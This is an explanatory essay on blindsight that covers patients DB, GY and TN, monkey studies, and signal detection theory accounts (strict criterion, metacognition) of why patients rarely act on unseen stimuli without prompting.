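# Why people with blindsight rarely act unprompted: strict criteria, low confidence or absent consciousness

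## Blindsight, prompted guesses and how detection is measured

Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) to respond with well above chance accuracy to things they say they do not see. V1 lies at the back of the brain and receives the largest share of the signal from the eyes. Each half serves the opposite half of the visual field, so a person who loses V1 on the right goes blind to the left of wherever they are looking, whichever eye they use. Neurologists call this homonymous hemianopia. The blind field is the part of the visual field where the patient reports no sight, and the rest is the sighted field.

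If an experimenter flashes a light in the blind field and asks what the patient saw, the patient says "nothing". If the experimenter insists on a guess about where the light was, the guess is often right. Patients are usually said to do nothing with this information outside such tests, and the usual explanation is that they are not conscious of it. But they may instead hold back because they demand unusually strong evidence before responding, or because they cannot tell when their blind-field vision is reliable, even though their brains process the stimulus.

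### How forced guessing revealed it

Foley and Kentridge, in *Type-2 Blindsight*, trace hints of leftover vision back to 1917, when George Riddoch described soldiers with bullet wounds to the visual cortex who noticed high-contrast things in their blind fields if the things moved or flickered. The soldiers were aware of the movement, and for decades researchers assumed that any sight left after such damage would be conscious. That was hard to reconcile with findings in monkeys, which could still detect visual stimuli and tell them apart after losing the primary visual cortex (V1) on both sides, whereas people with damage to V1 said they were blind.

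Part of the difference came from the method. A monkey can't report what it sees, so the experimenter makes it choose and counts the correct choices. In the early 1970s researchers gave patients the same kind of test. Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost reported in 1973 that patients could, on command, move their eyes towards a light in the blind field. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* recounts that the patients said they were unaware of the light and had responded by chance.

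A year later Lawrence Weiskrantz and three colleagues published experiments with a patient known as DB and named the phenomenon blindsight. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the experiments. DB first moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements matched its position only weakly. When he reached for the place with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one, and he did better with larger shapes.

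Weiskrantz's group defined blindsight as visual capacity in a blind field without *acknowledged* awareness. The word "acknowledged" ties the definition to what patients say and leaves open what they experience. Many later writers dropped it and defined blindsight as vision without awareness, which assumes an answer to the question the experiments were supposed to settle.

### DB and GY

DB was born in 1940 and had a tangle of malformed blood vessels at the back of the right side of his brain. Surgeons removed it in 1973. They cut about 6 cm forward from the rear tip of the brain and thought they had taken out most of the right V1. He lost the left half of his visual field. Nobody has mapped the lesion carefully, because metal clips from the operation rule out the necessary scan.

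Thirty years later Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to ‘sighted-sight’?*, tested DB with a small, faint patch of stripes. The patch appeared in one of two successive time intervals, and he had to say which. He was right 87% of the time in his blind field, but only 50% of the time, which is chance, at the same distance from the centre of gaze in his sighted field. Six people of his age with normal vision did little better than that. DB found the sighted-field trials tiring, but said the blind-field trials were no problem and that he was "just guessing" in them.

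GY, the other patient on whom much of the literature is based, injured his head in a road accident at age eight. Baseler, Morland and Wandell (1999), in *Topographic organization of human visual areas in the absence of input*, found a large lesion covering most of his left V1. It spared the rear tip, which serves the centre of gaze, so he sees normally there but appears blind beyond about 2.5 degrees to the right. He also has a smaller lesion in the right parietal lobe, but his responses to things on his left are normal. When other researchers flashed a bright white spot, about as large as a thumbnail at arm's length, he consistently reported nothing across almost all of the blind field. Yet he can judge which way a spot is moving there, almost without error in some conditions, and can to some extent discriminate colour, orientation and facial expressions. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight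 revisited*, had him copy the path of a moving target with his hand, which he could do throughout the blind field.

Visual signals can bypass the damaged V1 by several routes. The retina sends fibres to ten places in the brain. Only a minority of these fibres bypass V1, but they still outnumber the fibres of the auditory nerve by five to one. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence for two main routes. One runs through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in eye movements. The other goes from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the thalamic relay that normally feeds V1, directly to later visual areas.

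Early critics proposed that blindsight might be explained by light scattering from the blind field into the sighted one, or by small surviving islands of V1. Weiskrantz cites a control for scatter that uses the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. Patients could not detect a light that fell on the spot but reliably detected the same light in the blind field around it, although scattered light should have helped in both places. Surviving islands are harder to dismiss in general, since one patient showed blindsight only within an island about a degree across. An eye-tracking search found no such islands in GY.

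Only a minority of patients with V1 damage have shown blindsight when tested. The damage often reaches beyond V1, the stimuli needed to detect blindsight differ from those that suit normal vision, and the sessions are long and tiresome for someone who believes they are guessing. So researchers have tested a few people intensively. Findings from GY, who was injured in childhood and had decades of practice in experiments, may not apply to an older person after a stroke.

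Fast movement or an abrupt flash can leave patients with a feeling that something happened. Researchers call this type 2 blindsight and use type 1 for correct responses without any acknowledged awareness. In one experiment, GY pressed one of two keys to indicate which direction a spot had moved, guessing if necessary, and one of two other keys to indicate whether he had experienced it at all. As contrast fell, he reported an experience on far fewer trials, but his judgements of direction stayed good.

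Foley and Kentridge warn against sorting patients into the two types, since most of them move from one to the other as the stimulus changes. DB's case suggests that a patient's awareness can also change when the stimulus stays the same. Trevethan and colleagues used an identical patch of stripes throughout. When they ran the blind-field trials in a separate block, he reported awareness on 80% of them, describing a feeling like a finger pointing through the screen but nothing he would call visual. When they mixed blind-field and sighted-field trials, he reported no awareness on the blind-field ones. His accuracy barely changed (87% and 84%). These results come from one man over 80 blind-field trials.

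### Prompted and unprompted use

Use of visual information is prompted when a person presses a key because the task requires an answer, and unprompted when they step round a chair or pick up a cup without being asked. Patients with blindsight seem to manage only prompted use. GY can trace moving targets with his hand, yet he recalled that as a boy he "used to walk into lamp-posts".

Thirsty people who see a glass of water reach for it without being asked to guess whether it is there. Conscious sight appears to make information available for whatever a person wants to do. So if people can use information from their blind field only to answer an experimenter's question, they seem to have lost conscious sight in that field.

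The observation that people with blindsight rarely act unprompted calls for some caution, because nearly everything known about DB and GY comes from tests that required an answer, which cannot show what a patient does unprompted. *Unconscious knowledge* cites a patient who steered round obstacles in a room when no task had been set.

### Two ways to ask about detection

In a yes-no task, the experimenter presents a stimulus on some trials and nothing on others, and the person says each time whether something was there. Perimetry, the clinical test that maps a blind field, is similar in that the patient presses a button on seeing a spot of light. In a two-interval forced-choice task, every trial contains a stimulus in either the first or the second interval, and the person must say which.

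Someone who is very reluctant to say "yes" can do badly in a yes-no task even when their eyes and brain are supplying usable evidence. The same reluctance has almost no effect in a forced-choice task, because the person can't answer "neither". They only have to pick the interval with the stronger signal, however weak both seem.

Tests that ask people to choose between "X or O", or "horizontal or vertical", also force an answer. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, points out that people can correctly name a line's orientation on trials where they deny there was a line. The evidence only needs to favour one orientation over the other, and it can do so while being too weak for the person to say they saw something.

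### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of detection, assumes that every trial produces an internal response whose strength varies from trial to trial, even when the stimulus does not. The strengths on blank trials form a bell curve, and those on target trials form another with a higher average. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same spread.

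Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the strength a response must reach before the person says "yes", measured from the midpoint between the curves. A criterion of zero is unbiased, and a high positive one is strict, or conservative.

A hit is a "yes" to a target and a false alarm is a "yes" to a blank. With Φ(x) for the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the rates are:

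hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

In two-interval forced choice the person compares two responses, one from each curve. The difference between them averages d′, but it carries the noise of both, which makes its standard deviation √2. The person is correct whenever the target interval produced the larger response:

forced-choice accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

The criterion has dropped out of the formula.

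Suppose a person has a d′ of 2 and a c of 2. The hit rate is Φ(−1), or 16%, and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−3), or 0.1%. If half the trials contain a target, this person is right on 58% of them, nearly always by saying "no". In forced choice, the same person scores Φ(1.41), or 92%. The table shows what happens when only the criterion changes.

| Criterion (d′ = 2 throughout) | "Yes" to targets | "Yes" to blanks | Correct in yes-no task | Correct in forced choice |
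|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 92% |
| c = 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 74% | 92% |
| c = 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 58% | 92% |

A criterion of 2 is realistic. Azzopardi and Cowey tested GY on both kinds of task in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, and Phillips gives the results as a c of about 2 for yes-no answers and about 0 for forced choice. Percent correct is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two tasks, since it mixes sensitivity with willingness to say "yes". Experimenters calculate d′ and c separately from the hit and false-alarm rates. With z as the inverse of Φ, d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and c is minus half the sum of the two z values. In the example, the z values are −1 and −3, so d′ and c are both 2, as before.

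At a false-alarm rate of roughly one "yes" in 740 blanks (0.1%), a session with a few hundred blanks may well produce no false alarms, and z has no finite value for a rate of zero. The experimenter must then adjust the counts, and the estimate depends partly on that adjustment. The √2 is an idealisation, and Phillips cites a review of the experimental literature that found little reason to rely on it in general.

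A patient who denies nearly every stimulus and then guesses 92% of them correctly need not have two visual systems, one for reporting stimuli and one for guessing, because a single signal and a strict criterion would produce both results. Phillips holds that this signal is conscious, and that blindsight is poor and unusual conscious vision that patients do not acknowledge because their criterion is so strict. The formulas alone are not enough to support this degraded-conscious-vision view, because either a cautious person who sees dimly or a person who sees nothing but occasionally has a strong hunch could say "yes" to 16% of targets.

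### What "low confidence" can mean

Confidence is how sure a person is that an answer was right. Experimenters usually ask for it after each answer, on a scale of perhaps 1 to 4. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, insist on separating two properties of such ratings. Metacognitive bias is their overall level. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well they separate a person's correct answers from their errors. (Specialists call the original judgement the "type 1" task and the confidence rating the "type 2" task. The labels have nothing to do with the two types of blindsight.)

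Meta-d′, one measure of metacognitive sensitivity, is the d′ that an ideal judge of their own answers would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a person's meta-d′ equals their d′, their confidence draws on all the evidence that went into their answers. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 and added noise to the confidence ratings only. The answers were as good as before, but meta-d′ fell to about 64% of d′.

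People may mean at least three different things when they say that a patient with blindsight has low confidence. Suppose three people all score 92 out of 100 in forced choice.

One of them has a strict criterion, which means this person needs a lot of evidence to say "yes". In a yes-no task, they say "yes" to very few targets but may be quite sure of each "yes" and of each mistaken "no".

Another person has low average confidence, rating all eight errors 1 and all 92 correct answers 2, and never using the upper half of the scale. These ratings still separate correct answers from errors perfectly.

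The last person's confidence does not track accuracy. They feel sure on 50 trials and unsure on the other 50, and are correct on 46 in each set. Their average confidence is middling, so they are not especially cautious, but their guesses are no more accurate when they feel sure. Telling them that their guesses are usually right would be true and might encourage them, but they still wouldn't know which guesses to trust.

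DB's "I'm just guessing" is consistent with any of these. Phillips emphasizes the strict criterion, whereas Fleming describes blindsight as good performance without insight into whether any particular answer was right, which is a failure of tracking. The two can occur together, and they are hard to distinguish when ratings are at the bottom of the scale. Fleming and Lau describe a shy subject who marks every trial as low confidence out of modesty. Ratings that never vary cannot correlate with accuracy, so this subject looks exactly like one who has no idea which answers were right.

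## What people and monkeys with blindsight do unprompted

The strongest version of the claim is that people with blindsight never act on blind-field information unless someone asks them to. One good counterexample would refute it, and there are several candidates, but how strong each one is depends on what counts as acting. A pupil may shrink when an unseen light comes on, or a walker may swerve without noticing. A person may also cross the room to fetch something they want, which is the only one of these three that resembles what sighted people do with what they see.

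### Where "never" comes from

Phillips traces the idea to the psychologist Anthony Marcel, who wrote in 1986 that patients make "no spontaneous attempt to grasp a glass of water" in the blind field even when they are thirsty. Phillips calls the remark notorious and mentions no experiment behind it. He also quotes later claims that unseen stimuli "never spontaneously induce behavior, even after extensive training" and that the abilities show up only "in forced laboratory settings". He cites Weiskrantz in 1997, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache in 2001, and Victor Lamme in 2006 jointly for these two claims.

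The second statement comes close to describing the researchers' method. From the 1973 eye-movement experiments onwards, they usually gave patients a visible or audible cue for when to respond. Experiments that always gave a cue couldn't establish the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1991 conclusion that without such cues the patient "simply fails to respond". Weiskrantz knew DB for many years, so his impression of what patients do deserves some weight, but it is much weaker evidence than a count of the occasions on which a patient could have used the blind field and didn't.

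Marcel's glass is also a poor test, because a patient who ignores it may not have the information that a glass is there. People reach for a glass only if they take something to be a glass, and Phillips objects that patients with blindsight lack the perception of form and objects that this requires. DB could tell an X from an O, but he knew it had to be one or the other, so any small difference in the outlines would have been enough. A thirsty person isn't told that an object must be one of two things. A glass on a table is also still and often transparent, whereas the vision these patients have left tends to be better for things that move, flicker or stand out strongly from the background.

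A fairer test would use something that patients have been shown to detect, such as the position of a large object. It would also block their sighted field, so that they couldn't use normal vision.

### TN in the corridor

The patient TN comes closest to meeting those conditions. Two strokes in 2003 destroyed his primary visual cortex (V1, or striate cortex), first on one side and then on the other. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described him in 2008 in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*. Clinical tests found him blind across the whole visual field, and brain imaging found no working visual cortex. In The Scientist's *Blind man aces obstacle course*, de Gelder pointed out that neither side of his brain was intact, so one side could not be compensating for the other.

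The researchers filmed him walking down a long corridor where they had put boxes, chairs and other office clutter. Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, a first-person account by one of them, describes him edging between a wastepaper basket and the wall and going round a camera tripod. He did not know that the obstacles were there or that he had made any special manoeuvres. According to a teaching page from Hanover College, the researchers had told him that the corridor was empty and that he would not need his cane, and he reluctantly agreed.

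They had asked him to walk, but nobody had asked him to avoid anything. If he believed what they told him, he had no reason to look out for obstacles. His avoidance was unprompted, unlike any button press in a laboratory, and it is hard to reconcile with "never".

But Yong (2008), in *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly with no visual awareness*, reports that in everyday life TN behaves like a blind person and finds his way with a stick. That is reasonable for someone who does not know he can steer round a tripod. His case is therefore evidence on both sides, because his vision guided his steps once he was walking, but he did not rely on it when deciding how to walk.

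Phillips mentions that the case is controversial but sets the controversy aside. The set-up gives some reasons for caution. The case involves only one man, and the main evidence is a film. A researcher walked behind him in case he stumbled. People used to getting about without sight may also learn something from the echoes of their footsteps, especially around large objects in a corridor. The film alone cannot show whether he was guided by vision or by these other cues, but comparison walks could, for instance with his eyes covered.

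It is also disputed whether TN's walk was spontaneous, voluntary behaviour. Phillips says that on the face of it the walk is a striking example. Although the walking was certainly voluntary, the swerving may not have been, since people correct their movements all the time without deciding to.

Derrien and colleagues describe a proposal that patients who can point or move their eyes towards unseen things rely on an "automatic pilot". It runs from the retina through the superior colliculus to areas towards the top and back of the brain. When GY made such movements in a scanner, these upper (dorsal) visual areas were active and the lower (ventral) ones were not. This fits a well-known theory by David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, which Allen-Hermanson (2010) describes in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*. On their theory, the ventral areas recognise objects and the dorsal areas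 guide movement. Losing V1 disables the ventral areas, but the dorsal ones keep working because they have another source of input.

If that is right, TN could steer round a tripod without recognising it as a tripod or anything else. The same explanation would cover reaching. Allen-Hermanson lists adjusting the grip to an object's size among the abilities of patients with blindsight. The experimenter prompts the reach, and the patient's hand adjusts to the object as part of it. In both cases the blind field shapes a movement that the person has already started for some other reason, so neither case shows the blind field giving someone a reason to start.

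This makes TN a less helpful example for Phillips than it first appears. Phillips limits his argument to intentional discrimination and excludes movement controlled by an automatic pilot. If an automatic pilot guided TN down the corridor, the walk falls outside the behaviour Phillips set out to explain. It still counts against the claim that unseen stimuli never affect behaviour without a prompt.

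Other effects of unseen stimuli are weaker still. Lights in the blind field can change the size of the pupils. *Task-Irrelevant Blindsight and the Impact of Invisible Stimuli* (Stoerig, 2011) notes that blind-field stimuli can alter how patients respond to targets they see, even when the unseen stimuli are irrelevant to the task. These effects are also unprompted, but it would be odd to say the patient was using the information.

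### Detecting targets without a cue

Phillips also cites an experiment in which Petra Stoerig left out the cues to test the belief that patients need to be told when to respond. She worked with three men, HK, BT and WF, who had lost V1 on one side as adults about six years earlier. All three had long experience of blindsight tests.

They looked at a dot in the middle of a screen and pressed a button whenever they thought a target had appeared in the blind field. The target was a grey disc, a little over 5 degrees across, shown for 0.3 seconds. Forty per cent of the stimulus slots contained a disc and the rest were blank. In some sessions a beep marked every slot, including the blank ones, so the men knew when a disc might appear but not whether one had. In other sessions there was no beep. The men sat, sometimes for six minutes or more, with nothing to indicate that anything was happening,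 and pressed when they felt inclined to.

Stoerig counted a press as correct if it came within 1.5 seconds of a disc. Some random presses would fall within these windows, so she compared the score with the share of the session that the windows took up. To control for stray light and eye movements, she also put some discs on the natural blind spot without telling the men.

They scored at chance on the blind spot. In the blind field, all three did better than chance without the beep, and their scores did not differ significantly from those in sessions with it. The beep did help in one region of HK's upper visual field, where he often reported vague shadows. In one typical session without the beep, he detected 46% of the discs in that region, compared with the 18% expected from random pressing.

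So patients don't need to be told when to respond. But the men had been told to press a button for discs, and Stoerig had instructed them to press "at least a few times" so that there would be something to analyse. In the sense used here, this was prompted use under a standing instruction. We don't know from this whether the men would respond to the same discs while doing something else, with no instruction to respond.

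Without the beep the men pressed less often, and the total for a session ranged from 1 to 354. Their ability to detect the discs did not measurably decline, at least where they reported seeing nothing, though the sample is too small to show that it stayed exactly the same. If patients hold back because they require strong evidence, we would expect removing the cue to make them less willing to press with little or no loss of ability, and this is how Phillips interprets the experiment.

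GY, unlike Stoerig's patients, did best without a cue when he was nearly always aware of something. In 1999 Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz tested him on ten-second trials in which he had to say where a target had appeared. At very high contrast he was almost perfect with or without a cue, and he reported some awareness on 98% of trials. At medium and low contrast the cue helped him, and he reported some awareness on 26% and 4% of trials respectively. Stoerig's patients managed without a cue even when they reported nothing, so a simple rule that awareness removes the need for prompting doesn't fit both sets of results.

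### Helen and the monkeys that answered "blank"

Monkeys have always been an awkward exception. Even the statement Phillips quotes, that unseen stimuli never induce behaviour, includes an exception for monkeys. The best known is Helen, who had lost V1 and was studied by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Allen-Hermanson quotes Humphrey's recollection that anyone who watched her moving about freely would have assumed her vision was almost back to normal.

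Humphrey adds that they would have been right, because he thinks Helen had largely recovered her visual perception. She is therefore not a straightforward case of an animal acting spontaneously on things it could not see, and she could not report what she saw. Her behaviour does show that a monkey can still make unprompted, visually guided movements after losing V1.

She differed from GY and DB in two ways that may matter more than her species. She had no intact half of the visual field to fall back on, so whenever she used her eyes she had to rely on what the operation had left. She also had years to learn. Derrien and colleagues attribute the extensive visually guided behaviour of a monkey without V1 to daily training.

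Age at the time of the damage may matter too. In the 1990s Tirin Moore and colleagues tested monkeys with V1 damage on one side. Monkeys operated on as adults did worse in the blind field when no visible signal announced the target, while those operated on in infancy located targets very accurately with or without the signal. One of the adult-lesion monkeys improved when retested, so practice may make up for part of the difference. GY, who was injured as a child, may have had a similar advantage to the monkeys operated on in infancy.

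In 1995, Alan Cowey and Stoerig published the monkey experiment most often cited in arguments about consciousness. Allen-Hermanson describes its two tasks. In the first, a monkey with V1 damage on the left side touched a square in the middle of a screen to start a trial. A light then flashed in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward for touching the place where it had flashed. The monkeys were right more than 90% of the time, including when the flash was in the blind field on the right.

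The second task added trials with no flash, on which the monkey had to touch a large white square on the left of the screen. Undamaged monkeys learned this easily. The monkeys with V1 damage touched the white square on the blank trials and also when a light flashed on the right. They had located the same kind of flash very well earlier, but now they classed it as blank. Cowey and Stoerig took this as evidence that the animals had no visual experience on that side, and so had blindsight.

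Surprisingly, the monkeys stopped touching the flash in the second task, even though doing so would still have earned a reward, as Allen-Hermanson points out. They were motivated and had learned the movement, and the information was presumably still reaching the brain. Allen-Hermanson suggests that a conscious judgement that nothing is there may override the unconscious command to reach, since a monkey cannot act on both with one arm. He also thinks this may be a clue to why human patients so rarely act unprompted.

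A strict criterion could also explain these results, and more simply. The first task was a forced choice, because it offered four corners and no way to answer "nothing". The second task offered a white square for that answer. A monkey with a weak signal and a strict criterion would touch the right corner in the first task and the white square in the second. Choosing between the two explanations requires measures of sensitivity and criterion, which the pattern of touches alone does not provide.

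### Were the monkeys just distracted?

Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected in 2006 that a monkey that fails to notice a flash in Cowey and Stoerig's second task may still have seen the flashes in the first task consciously, because the tasks make different demands. In the first, the monkey only has to touch what flashes, while in the second it must also remember what to do if nothing flashes. Mole and Kelly argued that the extra load on memory could narrow the monkey's attention and make it miss things on the side where its vision was damaged, much as people absorbed in a demanding task can miss a person in a gorilla suit. In the earliest experiments most flashes came on the left, which would also have drawn attention there. Mole and Kelly accepted that later versions had corrected this, but thought that the difference in memory load remained.

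Allen-Hermanson concedes the point about method. The human case for blindsight rests on two conflicting responses to the same stimulus, whereas Cowey and Stoerig compared responses across two separate tasks. But he does not accept that inattention is the better explanation, because the monkeys' pattern of abilities doesn't fit it. People with dorsal simultanagnosia, a severe attention disorder, can recognise a single object but cannot locate it by touch. These monkeys could touch a flash but couldn't recognise fruit in the blind field, or even a model snake, which should be especially likely to attract a monkey's attention. They failed even when they seemed to be attending to that side.

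The comparison makes a general attention disorder unlikely. It provides less evidence against the narrower possibility that a weak signal is outcompeted when the task gets harder, which could happen without such a disorder.

Allen-Hermanson proposed an experiment to settle the matter. Before surgery, the monkey would learn to touch a green square if something appeared and a red one if nothing did. It would then learn to touch one part of the green square for an X and another part for an O. After surgery, an X would appear in the blind field. A distracted monkey should touch either part of the red square at random. A monkey with blindsight should also touch the red square, for "nothing there", but tend to pick the part that corresponds to X. He admits that the monkey might not apply to the red square what it had learned on the green one.

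Whichever side is right, these monkeys had information good enough for over 90% accuracy in one task but did not use it in another. Their brain damage was the same in both tasks, which differed in what the monkeys had to do and which answers were available.

### Why everyday behaviour is hard to interpret

Most people with blindsight can still see in part of their visual field, so their everyday behaviour can hide an ability in the blind field or falsely suggest one. Someone who can turn their head and look has no need to rely on the blind side. A patient who steps round a chair on the blind side may have seen it a moment earlier on the way into the room. To know which field an object fell in, an observer has to know where the patient was looking, which is difficult to record outside a laboratory.

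GY's walking into lamp-posts is only weak evidence that he didn't use his blind field unprompted, because he was describing his boyhood, before decades of experiments, and lamp-posts don't move. He also says that he "used to" walk into them, and he may have stopped because he learned to look to his right, because his blind-field vision improved, or both. The best-known facts about how these patients behave in ordinary life, including TN's use of a stick, are anecdotes of this kind.

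Training also makes spontaneous actions harder to interpret. The people who perform best in experiments have often spent years learning what a blind-field stimulus is like and have been told repeatedly to guess. If they act spontaneously, the practice may be the reason. A newly injured patient has had no such practice or feedback and believes they can see nothing on one side. If they don't act on that side, the reason may be this belief more than the limits of their vision.

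Some philosophers divide patients into spontaneous actors, who can respond to the blind field as sighted people would, and non-spontaneous actors, who need a prompt. They find no connection between this division and the one between type 1 and type 2 blindsight, so patients who feel that something happened are not regularly the ones who act on it. In the better-documented cases, acting unprompted seems to depend on the situation rather than on a fixed trait. TN would be a spontaneous actor in the corridor but not in the street. Stoerig's patients kept detecting discs when the beeps stopped, but pressed less. The monkeys reached for a flash or ignored it depending on whether "blank" was an available answer.

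Even Phillips, who rejects the usual conclusion about consciousness, accepts that blind-field stimuli rarely prompt spontaneous responses. The evidence supports nothing stronger than "rarely", and even that rests partly on the absence of contrary reports. A theory must explain why people with blindsight seldom start an action because of something in the blind field, when the same information can guide a movement already under way or an answer to a question. It must also explain why this varies so much between patients and between tasks.

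## How a strict criterion or poor self-monitoring could produce inaction

People with healthy brains can also guess well about things they say they cannot see. In studies like one the psychologist Boris Sidis published in 1898, experimenters showed people stimuli that were very dim or far away. The participants complained that they couldn't see them, but guessed well above chance. Sidis concluded that people contain a "secondary subwaking self" that perceives what the waking self cannot. As Phillips recounts, later researchers who used signal detection theory explained the results much more simply, by proposing that the participants saw the stimuli dimly, which was enough to beat chance but not enough for them to say they had seen anything.

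Theories of blindsight disagree in the same way about why patients fail to act. Patients may be cautious about a weak signal, or they may be able to use the signal to answer an experimenter's question but not to start an action. They may also be judging the signal by a standard that suited their vision before the injury but no longer does.

### Dim sight and a strict criterion

Campion, Latto and Smith applied the simpler explanation to blindsight in 1983, in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* In a passage that Phillips quotes, they wrote that blindsight is "no more than the effect of using different decision criteria with degraded vision". They argued that the patients' answers were not enough to establish performance without awareness, so the simpler account should stand until there was a better one. They did not claim that anyone who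 performs above chance must be conscious of the stimulus.

Phillips's degraded-conscious-vision view goes further, and he uses a diagram to explain how patients could deny what they see and still guess well. Suppose a faint line, either horizontal or vertical, appears on some trials. The diagram plots each trial as a point, with the person's evidence for a horizontal line increasing to the right and their evidence for a vertical line increasing upward. Blank trials cluster in the bottom left corner, horizontal lines further to the right, and vertical lines higher up.

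The person says there was a line only if they judge the point to be far enough from the blank cluster. To guess the orientation, they only need to know which side of the diagonal the point is on, and the diagonal also runs through the region where they say "no line".

Phillips models blindsight by moving the detection boundary outwards until nearly every line falls on the "no" side, while leaving the diagonal where it was. For example, each cluster of lines might be 2 standard deviations from the blank cluster, and a person might say "yes" only if one of the two quantities is more than 4 standard deviations above its blank average. They would then say "yes" to about 2% of lines, but name the orientation correctly on about 92% of the rest.

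The diagram doesn't explain why the boundary should be so far out. Phillips takes part of his answer from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who in 1968 used the term criterion content for the aspect of an experience that a person uses to answer the experimenter's question. Kahneman was writing about masking, in which a second shape, shown close in time to a target, makes the target hard to see. Observers may detect the target by its outline, or they may notice only that the mask looks dimmer or seems to expand. Noticing a change in the mask is enough to get the answer right, but these observers will probably say no if asked whether they saw the target.

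Phillips thinks something similar happens in blindsight, and that whatever patients experience in the blind field is so unlike normal sight that they are reluctant to call it seeing. Equal performance in the blind and sighted fields wouldn't show that the experiences were alike. A colour-blind driver, for example, can recognise a stop light by its position without seeing it as other drivers do.

A strict criterion for reporting sight may explain why patients say they see nothing, but it doesn't explain why they fail to act. People often act on things they would hesitate to say they saw, such as a movement at the edge of vision. If patients were strict only about the word "see", they would deny seeing a chair and still step round it. A strict criterion would explain their inaction only if they also applied it to judging whether anything is there at all.

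Phillips argues that voluntary actions depend on a criterion just as reports do. Patients are strict when they answer aloud or press buttons, so it would be unsurprising if they were strict about other actions too. This argument is reasonable, but it extends a finding about answers in experiments to behaviour at home, where people have different things to gain and lose.

Phillips gives an example of how a strict criterion could make someone look unable to use what they know. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to choose the place where a patch of stripes had *not* appeared. At high contrast he wrongly chose the place where it had appeared on 62% of trials, almost as often as when they asked him to choose that place (64%). They took this as proof that the information was unconscious. Phillips suggests that GY may have been following a natural rule of choosing as usual unless he saw the stripes, in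 which case he would choose the other place. If he rarely counted himself as seeing them, he would rarely switch. Much everyday behaviour follows rules of this kind, such as stopping if you see a car.

Phillips's theory predicts that patients will acknowledge more awareness if an experimenter changes the instructions or rewards to loosen the criterion. If the criterion stays fixed, a stronger stimulus should improve their guesses and make them more likely to report it. By the same reasoning, they should act unprompted more often when they expect something to be there or when missing it would have bad consequences. Even if their confidence is low, it should be somewhat higher when they are right, because the answer and the confidence come from the same signal.

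### When caution makes sense

Outside the laboratory, there is usually nothing in any particular place that calls for action. A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a target is present on a proportion p of occasions, and that missing one is exactly as bad as acting when nothing is there. The best policy is to act only when a target is more likely than not. For the bell curves of signal detection theory, this gives

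best c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

With a d′ of 2 and targets on 1% of occasions, the best criterion is ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. Over 10,000 occasions, the person would act on about 10 of the 100 targets and about 5 times when nothing was there. An observer would conclude that the person ignores what is in front of them, even though they would score 92% in two-interval forced choice.

Rarity matters much less when vision is good. With a d′ of 6, the best criterion for the same rare targets is about 0.8, and a person using it acts on 99% of them. So a person could set criteria sensibly and consistently in both halves of the visual field and still act on targets in only one.

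The best criterion also depends on the stakes. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless action, the best criterion for a d′ of 2 falls to about 1.1, and the person acts on 44% of targets. A sensible person should therefore be much more willing to step round a possible lamp-post than to reach for a possible glass.

The rarity of targets cannot explain why patients are also strict in laboratory yes-no tasks. GY's criterion in Azzopardi and Cowey's task was about 2. With a d′ of 2, that criterion would be optimal only if about one trial in 56 contained a target, and targets in such tasks are usually far more common.

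If patients were just being sensibly cautious, they should also be equally strict in both fields when they perform equally well in both. But GY reported awareness much less often in the blind field, even when experimenters had weakened the sighted-field stimuli so that his accuracy was equal in both. Michel and Lau argue in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, a reply to Phillips, that a generally cautious personality or strategy cannot explain a difference between two fields in the same person during the same experiment. Phillips can answer that the experiences differ between the fields and so call for different criteria, but that explains GY's reports by the difference in experience rather than by sensible caution.

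### A criterion left over from before the injury

Ko and Lau (2012), in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition*, tried to explain four findings together. Patients use an unusually strict criterion in detection tasks and are less sensitive in them than expected from their forced-choice results. They also have low confidence in discrimination tasks, and this confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right.

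Ko and Lau propose that the brain keeps a running estimate of how strong and noisy its own visual signals are, and sets its criterion accordingly. The injury weakens the signals, but on their account the brain does not update its estimate correctly, so the patient still requires the kind of evidence that a healthy visual system used to supply. The patient need not feel cautious for this failure of self-monitoring to occur.

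In an invented example, a person has a d′ of 6 before the injury and says "yes" to any response more than 3 standard deviations above the average for blanks. This cut-off is halfway between the averages for blanks and targets, so c is 0. The injury reduces d′ to 1.5 without changing the noise. If the person keeps the same cut-off, c rises to 2.25 and most responses to targets now fall below the cut-off.

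| | Before the injury | After, with the old cut-off | After, with a new cut-off at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| "Yes" to targets | 99.9% | 7% | 77% |
| "Yes" to blanks | 0.1% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Correct in forced choice | almost 100% | 86% | 86% |

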